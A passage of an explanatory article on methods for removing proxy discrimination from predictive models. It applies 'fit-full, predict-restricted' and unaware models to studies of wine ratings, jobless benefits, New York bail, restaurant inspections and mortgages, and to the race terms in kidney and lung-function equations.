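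A change in population can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the bank opens branches in a city where education is unrelated to group membership, A makes up 55 percent of borrowers at both education levels, and the default rates for each combination of group and education stay the same. Then 45.5 percent of borrowers with low education and 15.5 percent of those with high education default, which matches the predictions of the fit-full, predict-restricted method. The unaware model is off by 2 and 3 percentage points, respectively, because it learned an association between education and group that does not exist in this city.

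### The wine experiment

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on about 6,500 wine ratings, a quarter of them for red wines. Wine type was the protected attribute, and the covariates were 10 measurements such as acidity and sugar. White wines scored 0.24 points higher than red wines on average, but lower than red wines with the same measurements.

To imitate discrimination, the researchers raised the ratings of a random 70 percent of the white wines by 1 point. They trained models on these altered ratings, then compared the models' predictions for new wines with both the altered and the original ratings.

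They also corrected a random forest, which combines many decision trees, treating it as a black box. They added the forest's prediction to a linear regression as a suspect covariate, alongside the measurements and wine type. They then subtracted the part of the forest's prediction that depends on wine type once the regression has accounted for the measurements.

This works for a secret commercial model because it requires only the model's predictions. But the reviewer must know the group of each person whose prediction is corrected, and subtracting one average difference leaves some of the attribute's influence if its effect varies between cases. A reviewer who can run the model with different inputs can instead average its predictions over the attribute's values.

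The table gives the root mean squared errors in rating points and the average prediction for white wines minus that for red wines.

| Model | Error on altered ratings | Error on original ratings | Gap, white minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, full model | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression, fit-full, predict-restricted | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression, all measurements suspect | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
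| Random forest, uncorrected | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Random forest, corrected | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, corrected, all measurements suspect | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Removing the influence of wine type made the predictions slightly worse on the altered ratings and better on the original ones, as the theory of biased labels predicts. The versions that treat every measurement as suspect did best on the original ratings, probably because the original gap of 0.24 is closer to their gap of zero than to a gap of about 0.6.

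The test was favourable to the method. The added bias was random and additive, so it raised the coefficient of wine type by 0.7 and left the other coefficients almost unchanged. Johnson and colleagues call this result trivial. Real judges might favour only sweet white wines, for example, and the coefficients of the measurements would then absorb part of the bias.

Some of the improvement also comes from spreading the added points more evenly. The alteration raised the average rating by about 0.5 points. The full linear model puts this excess on white wines, overrating them by about 0.7 points, whereas fit-full, predict-restricted overrates all wines by about 0.5. The total excess is the same, but the even spread gives a lower squared error because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately.

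Johnson and colleagues did not test an unaware model, so the experiment does not show whether fitting with wine type works better than leaving it out. It probably does in this case. The researchers note that the measurements predict wine type almost perfectly, so an unaware model could have reproduced most of the added bias.

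## Results for jobless benefits, bail, restaurant inspections and mortgages

Unlike the wine experiment, the bail and mortgage studies compare the method with an unaware model, which leaves out the protected attribute. They therefore show what the method adds beyond omitting that attribute. The studies of unemployment benefits and restaurant inspections are more useful for judging which covariates the method can handle. All four studies used past records, and none used the method to make decisions about real people or businesses.

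### Unemployment benefits

Pope and Sydnor took their data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US programme that began in 1993. States predict which claimants are likely to use up their unemployment benefits, and require those with high predictions to attend employment or training services early in their claim. According to *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the predictors include education, occupation and job tenure. Between 2002 and 2006, states referred an average of 15 percent of the claimants they scored, and 11 percent completed the services.

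Under New Jersey's rules for the programme, in the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process*, each claimant's probability comes from "coefficients assigned to nondiscriminatory variables", which must include industry, occupation or both. That wording does not rule out a proxy effect.

For example, suppose that 50 percent of women and 40 percent of men use up their benefits, whatever their occupation. Women make up 80 percent of claimants from care work, 10 percent of those from construction and 45 percent of all claimants. An unaware model predicts 48 percent for care workers and 41 percent for construction workers, although occupation itself makes no difference. The fit-full, predict-restricted method predicts 44.5 percent for both. Its formula also contains only occupation, so it too would seem to satisfy the New Jersey wording.

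Pope and Sydnor base their claim about accuracy on a comparison between their method and a ban on contentious variables such as zip codes. A ban discards all the information those variables contain about a claimant's prospects, so the method has an easy advantage. An unaware model that kept the contentious variables would be a harder test, because it should predict at least as accurately as the method on the same population.

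It is unclear who gains when a state removes a proxy effect from these scores, because a high score brings help with finding a job but also an obligation to attend. The scores may also have bigger problems, since GAO found that many states had not regularly maintained their models and that some models might no longer identify the right claimants. A state that refits an old model could apply the method at the same time if it has data on claimants' sex and race.

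### Bail in New York

The bail study gives enough detail to calculate the size of the proxy effect. Yang and Dobbie started with all 1.46 million arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. An arraignment is the first court appearance, at which a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what terms. New York judges could set bail only to make sure defendants returned to court, so Yang and Dobbie predict who will miss a court date.

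The researchers kept cases with Black or white non-Hispanic male defendants, complete records and no final decision at arraignment, which left 379,048 cases. They fitted their models on the 264,379 cases in which the defendant was released before trial. In this sample, 76 percent of defendants are Black. About 16 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants missed at least one court date.

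The models use 11 covariates, including age, current charges, past convictions and past missed court dates. Yang and Dobbie chose them to resemble the inputs of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent risk score from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. The real score leaves out neighbourhood and socioeconomic status, but the study's models include the average income in the county of arrest, so some of the proxy effect comes from a variable that the real score does not use.

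In the full model, Black defendants are 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same covariates. Leaving race out changes several weights. A drunk-driving charge lowers the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, and ten additional years of age lower it by 2.8 points instead of 2.6. Drunk-driving charges are more common among white defendants (12 percent) than Black defendants (4 percent), so the model without race partly uses the charge as a proxy for being white.

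The omitted-variable identity reproduces this shift. When Yang and Dobbie regressed race on all the covariates, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted probability of being Black by 22.3 percentage points. Multiplying 0.223 by the direct effect of 3.5 points gives 0.8 points, the difference between the two weights.

### How large the proxy effect is

The average predictions do not support Yang and Dobbie's description of the proxy effects as substantial. Together, the 11 covariates explain only 8.5 percent of the variation in race, so by the group-gap formula, leaving race out of the estimation adds 3.5 × 0.085, or about 0.3 percentage points, to the gap between the average predictions for Black and white defendants.

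Applying the published weights to each group's average covariates gives about the same answer. The gap is 5.6 points in the full model, which rounds to the recorded difference of about 6 points. It is 2.4 points in the unaware model and 2.1 points with fit-full, predict-restricted. Simply leaving race out thus removes 3.2 of the 3.5 points of direct effect.

Individual predictions barely change either. The differences between the two models' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, compared with about 7 points for the unaware model's predictions.

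Counting past missed court dates in full affects the group gap about eight times as much as the proxy effect does. Black defendants in the sample had missed 1.89 dates on average and white defendants 0.86, and each missed date adds 2.4 points to the predicted risk. This difference contributes 2.5 points to the gap, and the other covariates roughly cancel each other out. Counting missed dates in full is open to dispute, because people whom the police arrest more often have more court dates to miss.

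### From predicted risk to release

A small change in predictions can still change decisions. To measure this, Yang and Dobbie simulated a court that releases a fixed share of defendants, starting with those at lowest predicted risk. They report the Black share of the people released, from which each group's release rate can be calculated. The table shows the results for a court that releases half of all defendants. The group gap is in percentage points, and the minorities-as-whites row uses a model fitted on white defendants alone.

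| Model | Group gap in predicted risk | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.6 | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Unaware model | 2.4 | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
| Fit-full, predict-restricted | 2.1 | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 2.1 | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Leaving race out cuts the difference between the groups' release rates from about 33 points to 17. Removing the proxy effect as well cuts it by roughly another 2.5 points, about eight times the 0.3-point change in average predicted risk.

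The change is larger because many defendants have similar predictions close to the court's cut-off for release. If each percentage point of predicted risk around the cut-off contained 8 percent of each group, a shift of 0.3 points between the groups would change the difference in their release rates by 2.4 points. Most defendants are far enough from the cut-off that the choice of model doesn't affect them.

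In the sample, the method releases about 1,200 more Black defendants and 1,200 fewer white defendants than the unaware model, which reduces the number of Black defendants detained by about 1 percent. The effect shrinks as the court releases more people, to about 700 more Black defendants released at a 70 percent release rate and 120 at 90 percent. Yang and Dobbie write that their algorithms substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. A reduction of 1 percent or less is hard to call substantial, although it would matter a great deal to the people affected.

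Their own estimate is higher, at 1,700 more Black defendants released if the city had used the method. That figure is consistent with a court releasing defendants in half of all 379,048 eligible cases, including those in which the defendant stayed in detention, if the method changed decisions in those cases at the same rate as in the sample.

The method loses very little accuracy. At a 50 percent release rate, the share of released defendants who miss court rises by 0.02 percentage points, which is about 26 people in the sample or 38 across all eligible cases. Yang and Dobbie's text gives 8, which does not match their table. At a 90 percent release rate, the method does slightly better than the unaware model, with 12.60 percent missing court instead of 12.61. This is possible because the unaware model's lower mean squared error does not guarantee the best result at every cut-off.

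### Different weights for white defendants

At a 50 percent release rate, the minorities-as-whites algorithm releases almost the same share of each group as fit-full, predict-restricted. It does less well at higher rates. At 70 percent, it releases slightly fewer Black defendants than the unaware model. At 90 percent, 12.9 percent of the defendants it releases miss court, compared with 12.6 percent under the unaware model, a difference of about 700 people in the sample.

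Its weights also reveal a weakness in the study's full model. Among white defendants, being ten years older lowers the risk by 1.2 points, less than half the figure for the whole sample. A property charge raises the risk by 2.6 points among white defendants but lowers it by 1.3 points in the full model. The covariates seem to relate to risk differently in each group, but the full model adds the same 3.5 points for Black defendants whatever their age or charge. A model that included interactions between race and the covariates, and whose predictions were averaged according to each group's share, would allow for these differences. Its proxy effect could be larger or smaller than 0.3 points.

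Yang and Dobbie also repeated the simulation with rearrest as the outcome. At a 50 percent release rate, fit-full, predict-restricted would release 1,600 more Black defendants citywide than the unaware model, and minorities-as-whites would release 3,800 more. The gap between the two algorithms is larger than it is for missed court dates. Rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what defendants do, so it is more affected by the biased policing that minorities-as-whites is meant to counter.

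### Outcomes only for people who went free

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court, so the sample leaves out 30 percent of the eligible cases. These cases are probably not typical, because judges see things that the data do not record, such as how a defendant behaves in court or how strong the evidence is.

This can distort the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose judges released Black defendants only when they seemed especially reliable, but gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt. Released Black defendants would then be safer than detained Black defendants with the same covariates, and the true direct effect would be larger than 3.5 points. The proxy effect would also be larger. If judges were instead stricter with white defendants, both effects would be smaller.

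Detention for reasons unrelated to risk distorts the estimates less. Leaving out defendants who stay in jail only because they cannot afford bail shrinks the sample, but does not bias the coefficients if people with more money are no more likely to return to court. That condition is doubtful too, because defendants without money may struggle to take time off work or pay for transport.

The simulation has the same limit. It divides people whom judges had released into those the algorithm would release and those it would detain. A real court would also have to score the riskier-looking defendants who are missing from the data, and these defendants could outnumber the people in the sample near the cut-off.

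### Restaurant inspections

Health departments in several American cities have tried using complaints and online reviews to decide which restaurants to inspect. Altenburger and Ho examined whether this brings customers' prejudices into public enforcement. They explain in Food Safety News (2019) that they combined more than 77,000 New York City inspections with food poisoning complaints from 2010 to 2017, and more than 13,000 Seattle-area inspections with 152,000 Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013.

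Customers were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about other restaurants with the same inspection score. Altenburger and Ho doubt that customers had noticed dangers that inspectors missed. Most risks arise in the kitchen, which diners don't see. Food poisoning also typically takes days to develop, but people often blame their last meal. The comparison relies on inspectors scoring Asian restaurants fairly, however. If inspectors were too lenient with them, some of the additional complaints could be justified.

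Here the outcome is a violation of hygiene rules, the covariate is the number of complaints, and the attribute is whether the restaurant is Asian. Fit-full, predict-restricted can make matters worse in this setting. Suppose both kinds of restaurant are equally clean on average, but Asian restaurants receive one more complaint each. Among restaurants of the same kind, each additional complaint is associated with a 2-point higher risk of a violation. The full model then predicts that an Asian restaurant's risk is 2 points lower than that of another restaurant with the same number of complaints, which exactly offsets the risk predicted from the extra complaint.

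Dropping that term removes the offset, so the average Asian restaurant gets a prediction 2 points too high. The unaware model does slightly better. If complaints explain 10 percent of the variation in the kind of restaurant, its prediction is 2 − 2 × 0.10 = 1.8 points too high. The proxy effect favoured Asian restaurants, and the method removes that effect but leaves the biased complaints in place.

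Treating complaints as a suspect covariate would close the gap in this example, but the health department would have to classify every restaurant by cuisine.

Altenburger and Ho tested Pope and Sydnor's method and found that it may also work poorly when the groups' covariates overlap too little. Low overlap is likely with review text, since a review that mentions dumplings or pho almost always describes an Asian restaurant. They found that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse.

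A simpler remedy is to leave the reviews out if they add little to the predictions. *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) found that past inspections predicted violations better than reviews did. Once a model included a restaurant's inspection history and other existing information about it, adding reviews did not significantly improve the predictions.

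Evidence from Boston supports the same conclusion. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with the city's inspection department to compare three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect: the inspectors' own judgment, the average number of past violations, and a random forest that used past inspections and Yelp data. Both algorithms did far better than the inspectors, but the random forest was only slightly better than the simple average. Boston would therefore lose little by ignoring Yelp reviews, and then it would not need to correct them for prejudice. The researchers also warn that algorithms have limited benefits if employees make their choices largely for other reasons.

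### Mortgages

For mortgages, the correct answer is known because the researcher added the discrimination to the data. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) used 2,067,993 American home-loan applications from 2018. Lenders denied 9.5 percent of applications from Hispanic or Latino people, who made up 7.2 percent of applicants, and 6.2 percent of the others. Tenev then randomly changed about 11 percent of the Hispanic approvals to denials, which roughly doubled the Hispanic denial rate.

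The models predict lenders' decisions, not whether borrowers repay. Every applicant receives a decision, so this avoids the bail study's problem of missing outcomes. But it also treats the original decisions, which may be discriminatory, as the standard of fairness.

Tenev trained boosted trees on the altered decisions, with covariates such as credit score, income, debts, property value, state and county, and compared four approaches:

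- **Exclusion** leaves ethnicity out, which gives an unaware model.
- **Averaging** is fit-full, predict-restricted. It averages 500 predictions for each applicant, using ethnicities drawn at random from the population.
- **The most favourable prediction** gives each applicant the better of the full model's predictions for the two groups.
- **Regularisation** penalises the model during training if its predictions are associated with ethnicity.

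The table shows the denial rates when a lender denies about 7.2 percent of all applicants, the same share as in the altered data. It also shows each model's AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen denied one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model or data | Hispanic applicants denied | Others denied | AUC, altered decisions | AUC, original decisions |
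|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Averaging | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Regularisation | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.688 | 0.704 |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | – | – |

Excluding the protected attribute reproduced most of the added discrimination. Averaging over it lowered the Hispanic denial rate by a further 3.8 percentage points and raised the rate for others by 0.3 points. Across all the applications, averaging would approve about 5,700 more Hispanic applicants and deny about as many more of the others.

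Averaging lowered AUC by 0.006 on the altered decisions and did not lower it on the original ones. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the differences of 0.001 on the original decisions are not enough to tell which method is best. The AUC for all applicants is also insensitive to changes in how Hispanic applicants are ranked, because they appear in few of the pairs that AUC compares. Among Hispanic applicants alone, AUC on the original decisions was 0.770 with averaging and 0.765 with exclusion.

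The averaged model still denies 13.5 percent of Hispanic applicants, compared with 9.5 percent in the original data. This 4-point difference does not measure remaining discrimination, because the lender in this comparison denies more people overall than the original lenders did, and a cut-off tends to magnify group differences by denying only the applicants with the worst scores. A fairer benchmark is a model trained on the original decisions without ethnicity. Tenev found that averaging and using the most favourable prediction both kept predictive power similar to that model's.

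Regularisation produced the smallest difference between the groups, but partly because it predicted badly. It identified the fewest applications that lenders had denied, and rejected the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved. Tenev tested only one strength of the penalty and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. A weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less, but a lender could not easily find the right strength because it would not have the fair decisions to compare with.

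### The majority's prediction for everyone

Averaging and the most favourable prediction gave nearly identical results because both relied mainly on the model for non-Hispanic applicants. Averaging gave that model a weight of 92.8 percent. The most favourable prediction used it for 97 percent of Hispanic applicants, because the added discrimination had made the Hispanic model's predictions less favourable.

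The averaged and most favourable predictions can differ more when there is less discrimination. In the original data, lenders denied 75 percent of Hispanic applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80 percent of their income, but 80 percent of other applicants with such debts. One possible reason is that these Hispanic applicants had strengths missing from the data, such as steadier jobs. Averaging would give them a prediction close to the less favourable one for the majority. When Tenev trained the model on the original decisions, the Hispanic version of the prediction was the most favourable for 18 percent of Hispanic applicants.

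Choosing the better prediction for everyone makes the average prediction too favourable. The lender then has to lower all the scores or tighten the cut-off, and Tenev notes that this can leave a larger difference in denial rates than the unaware model does.

### Discrimination by neighbourhood

The method is well suited to random denials because they raise the denial risk of most Hispanic applicants by a similar amount. Tenev therefore ran a second test with the same number of added denials, all in the neighbourhoods with the highest shares of Hispanic residents. These denials affected everyone who applied there, including people who were not Hispanic.

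The most favourable prediction repeated two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. It compares the two groups within the same place, and both groups had been denied in these places. The unaware model also reproduced much of the discrimination, although its location data gave only each applicant's county, not their neighbourhood.

Averaging did much better, but Tenev this time averaged over county as well as ethnicity, whereas the method that takes the most favourable prediction still compared only the two ethnic groups. Averaging over ethnicity alone would probably have left most of the discrimination in place, because the full model would have attributed it to location. The test shows that reclassifying county as a protected attribute can work, but it doesn't show that averaging is better than taking the most favourable prediction.

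A lender can make this correction only if it already suspects location, and the correction discards any legitimate information that county provides about an application. Tenev's formula keeps each applicant's state but substitutes counties from the whole country, so many of the 500 predictions are for impossible places, such as a Texan county in Maine, for which the model has no data.

### Why the results differ in size

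Compared with the unaware model, averaging lowered the denial rate of Hispanic mortgage applicants by 3.8 points but raised the release rate of Black defendants in New York by only 0.6 points. The decisions and cut-offs differ, but the two parts of the proxy effect help explain why one change was larger.

The direct effect was larger for mortgages than for bail. Tenev's alteration added about 10 points to the Hispanic denial rate, while the direct effect on missed court dates was 3.5 points. The mortgage covariates probably also revealed more about group membership, because the mortgage data cover the whole country and the Hispanic share of the population varies greatly between counties. New York City has only five counties, and average county income explains 1.6 percent of the variation in defendants' race.

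A bail model with more detailed location data could have a much larger proxy effect. If adding zip codes raised the explained share of the variation in race from 8.5 to 50 percent and the direct effect stayed at 3.5 points, the proxy effect would add 1.75 points to the group gap instead of 0.3.

The mortgage figures give little indication of how much averaging would change at a real lender, because Tenev chose the amount of discrimination. In the original data, the denial rates differ by 3.3 points before any adjustment for credit scores, income or debts, so the direct effect there is probably well below 10 points.

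## Removing race from kidney and lung equations

Tenev could compare the mortgage predictions with fair decisions only because he had added the discrimination himself. Kidney function is a better test because doctors can measure the true value and calculate each prediction's error.

If a bank underestimates a borrower's risk, the borrower gets a cheaper loan, but a patient rarely gains from a wrong estimate of their own kidney function, and an error in either direction can lead to the wrong treatment. Predictions that are right on average but too low for one group and too high for another are therefore harder to defend in medicine than in lending or bail.

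### The race term in the 2009 kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60 millilitres per minute. To measure GFR, they inject a substance and track how fast the body clears it. This is slow, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

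The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the standard equation in 2009. Its researchers regressed the logarithm of measured GFR on the logarithm of creatinine, age, sex and race. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the result is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* attributes the factor of 1.159 to differences in measured GFR between Black and other participants. At the same measured GFR, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average. In a regression on logarithms, the direct effect of race becomes a multiplier, so the equation raises every Black patient's estimate by 15.9 percent.

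### Dropping the term or refitting the equation

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of removing race. The simpler one, which some hospitals had already adopted, keeps the 2009 equation and deletes the factor of 1.159. This is fit-full, predict-restricted with non-Black patients as the reference group. The other refits the regression on the same data without race, which gives an unaware model. A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended this refitted version, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, for all US laboratories (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*).

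Medicine has therefore largely adopted the kind of model that fit-full, predict-restricted is meant to improve on. Inker and colleagues did not test a version that averages over race, but we can calculate one from their coefficients. Black people made up 31.5 percent of participants in the fitting data, so averaging multiplies the non-Black estimate by 1 + 0.315 × 0.159, or 1.05. The table shows the estimates for men with a creatinine level of 1.5.

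| Equation | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Black patient | 71.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 |
| 2009, non-Black patient | 61.4 | 53.2 | 46.2 |
| Race term dropped, any patient | 61.4 | 53.2 | 46.2 |
| 2009 averaged over race, any patient | 64.5 | 55.9 | 48.5 |
| Refitted in 2021, any patient | 63.8 | 56.4 | 49.8 |

The last two rows differ by less than 3 percent, so the proxy effect is small for these patients, and it comes mainly from age. In the data used for fitting, 14 percent of participants under 40 were Black, compared with about 40 percent of older participants. Each additional decade of age lowers the estimate by 6.0 percent in the refitted equation, compared with 6.9 percent in the original. This difference implies, by the omitted-variable identity, that the share of Black participants rose by about 6 percentage points per decade of age, holding sex and creatinine constant.

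The choice of constant matters more here. The 2009 equation puts a 50-year-old Black man with this creatinine level above the threshold of 60, and every other version puts him below it.

### Errors against measured filtration

Inker and colleagues checked the equations on 4,050 other people with measured GFR, 579 of them Black. They also tested equations that add cystatin C, a blood protein that the kidneys also filter. The table shows the median error (estimated minus measured GFR, in millilitres per minute) and the share of estimates within 30 percent of the measured value.

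| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, race term dropped | −3.4 | +0.6 | 90.8% | 92.4% |
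| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

In the original creatinine equation, the constant of 141 applies to non-Black patients. Deleting the race term therefore changes only the estimates for Black patients, whose median error goes from 3.7 too high to 7.1 too low. Refitting the equation without race adjusts the constant and the other coefficients to fit everyone in the data. Compared with deleting the term, this raises all estimates by about 5 percent at typical ages, which reduces the median error by 3.5 for Black patients and increases it by 3.4 for non-Black patients.

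The difference between the two groups' errors is 7.6 under both methods. Inker and colleagues also refitted the equation giving Black participants weights from 0 to 100 percent, which changed the error in each group but not the difference between them. Averaging over race would not remove this difference either, because a formula that predicts without race can only divide it between the groups.

In the new data, the original equation overestimated GFR by 3.2 more for Black participants than for others, so the race factor was too large. A race correction about 70 percent as large would have made the two groups' errors roughly equal. Part of the overestimate may reflect how the studies measured GFR. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in measurement methods, the original equation was unbiased for Black participants and underestimated GFR for the others, but the difference between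 the groups stayed the same.

For Black participants, the share of estimates within 30 percent hardly differs between the three creatinine equations once we allow for chance. But 30 percent is a wide margin, and doctors also act on narrower stages of kidney disease. Dropping the race term lowered the share of Black participants placed in the correct stage from 63 to 59 percent, while refitting lowered it only to 62 percent.

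Cystatin C reduces the problem because its level depends less on race at a given GFR. The race factor in the combined equation is only 1.08, and refitting reduces the difference between the groups' errors to 3.0. Better information about the patient's body therefore reduces the problem more than any choice of constant.

### What a wrong estimate does to a patient

A low estimate of kidney function can lead to earlier treatment for kidney disease, but also to a false diagnosis or the loss of a useful drug option. A high estimate can lead doctors to miss the disease or prescribe a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot clear. Inker and colleagues expect the refitted equation to increase the risks of low estimates for Black patients and the risks of high estimates for everyone else.

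*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deleting the race term would raise the share of Black American adults classed as having moderate or worse kidney disease from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, an increase of about 981,000 people.

Underestimating GFR can harm cancer patients. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early drug trials and ten drugs whose dose or eligibility depends on GFR. Dropping the race term increased the number of patients who would get a reduced dose or no treatment by 61 to 163 percent, depending on the drug. If the lower estimates are wrong, these patients needlessly lose some of the benefit of chemotherapy. The refitted equation would change fewer decisions, because it lowers Black patients' estimates by less.

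### The dispute over kidney estimates

Critics of the race term object that race is a social category and that one multiplier ignores the variety among Black people. They also argue that the term delays care by making sick patients look healthier. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* supports this last argument. Among Black participants with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, the measured average was 31.8. The equation gave an average of 34.9 with the race term and 30.1 without it, so the estimate was closer to the measured value without the term.

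In *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) attribute this result to how the earlier study selected patients. A group selected for low measured GFR includes some people whose GFR is unusually low for their creatinine level, so even an equation that is unbiased across all Black patients will overestimate GFR in that group. They concluded that removing the race term would introduce bias.

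The statistical point is sound, but it does not fully answer the clinical concern. Patients with low GFR are the ones who need specialist care and transplants, and an equation that overestimates their kidney function can delay both, whatever the statistical reason for the error.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the race term on grounds of equal treatment. He argues that the original equation led to the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. In the validation data, the original equation came closer to this than either creatinine equation without race, but it did not fully achieve it. Williams also cites a projection that the refitted equation would remove a chronic kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults.

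A race term estimated in one country may not suit another. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, published in January 2026, measured GFR in people in England with moderate kidney disease. The refitted creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for white participants, but deleting the race term from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black participants. The study found no evidence of ethnic differences in accuracy for any equation that included cystatin C.

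HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* reports a second study by Hsu's team, in which using genetic ancestry instead of race gave similar estimates, and estimates from cystatin C needed neither race nor ancestry. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people with African ancestry. Race may partly be a proxy for such variants, which many Black people do not carry. Testing for the variants or measuring cystatin C could correct individual estimates, while a race term can only correct a group's average.

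### Transplants after the change

In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20. With the race term, a Black patient's estimate fell to 20 only when the same equation without the term gave 17.3. A lower estimate helps the patient here, but crediting one candidate with waiting time moves others back.

In July 2022, the national transplant network banned formulas that include race. From 5 January 2023, it also required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the race term had held back, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. A candidate qualifies if records show a GFR above 20 with the race term and no higher than 20 without it. SRTR, the national transplant registry, notes that hospitals may use any formula that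 excludes race.

That freedom affects who qualifies for the correction. If a hospital drops the race term, candidates with a recorded GFR of up to 23.2 qualify. With the refitted equation, the limit for a 50-year-old man is about 21.7, so the range of qualifying values is about half as wide.

Researchers in Boston analysed 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. Right after the policy began, Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Boston Medical Center, whose researchers took part, says hospitals have used the corrections inconsistently.

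*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received extra waiting time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their case.

These results show the effect of compensating people for past estimates. They are not evidence that the new equations are more accurate, because the correction would have moved Black candidates up the list even if the original estimates had been right.

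There is less evidence on routine diagnosis since the change. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) reported that health systems had adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, so a patient's estimate can still depend on where they are tested. A 2026 study in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found that at least 98.9 percent of participants kept the same classification for kidney disease. This is unsurprising in a general population, where most people are far from the threshold.

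### Building a race-neutral norm for lungs

A lung test directly measures how much air a person can breathe out in total and in the first second. Equations are used to predict the normal range for these volumes, based on healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. Doctors often treat a result in the lowest 5 percent for that group as abnormal. The 2012 equations from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) also used race. They set a lower normal range for Black people, so a lung volume considered abnormal for a white patient could be considered healthy for a Black patient.

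Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023), in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, describe the replacement, GLI Global, which they made by refitting the equations to the same data on about 74,000 people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the new version leaves out race but weights each person by group, so that groups with few people in the data count for more.

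*Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* calls the result a weighted average of the race-specific equations. That makes it sound like averaging over the attribute with a chosen reference distribution, but there is a difference. Giving two groups equal total weight fixes their overall shares at 50 percent. Their shares at a given height or age still vary. With covariates x, the weighted share of group A is

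P(x | A) / [P(x | A) + P(x | B)]

In the loan data, this is 71 percent for low education and 21 percent for high education. An unaware model fitted with these weights predicts default rates of 47.1 and 12.1 percent, a difference of 35.0 points, so almost the entire 5-point proxy effect remains. The analyst would have to weight each person by the inverse of their group's share among people with the same covariates to remove it. The size of any proxy effect in GLI Global depends on how much the groups differ in height and age.

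Combining groups also changes the cut-off for an abnormal result. Suppose healthy people in two equally large groups have average lung volumes of 4.0 and 3.5 litres, and volumes within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres. With separate norms, 5 percent of healthy people in each group are classed as abnormal. With a combined norm, the cut-off is about 2.83 litres, and 1 percent of healthy people in the first group and 9 percent in the second are classed as abnormal. If the difference between the groups is harmless, the combined norm causes more missed disease in the first group and more false alarms in the second.

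### Whether the old lung norms hid disease

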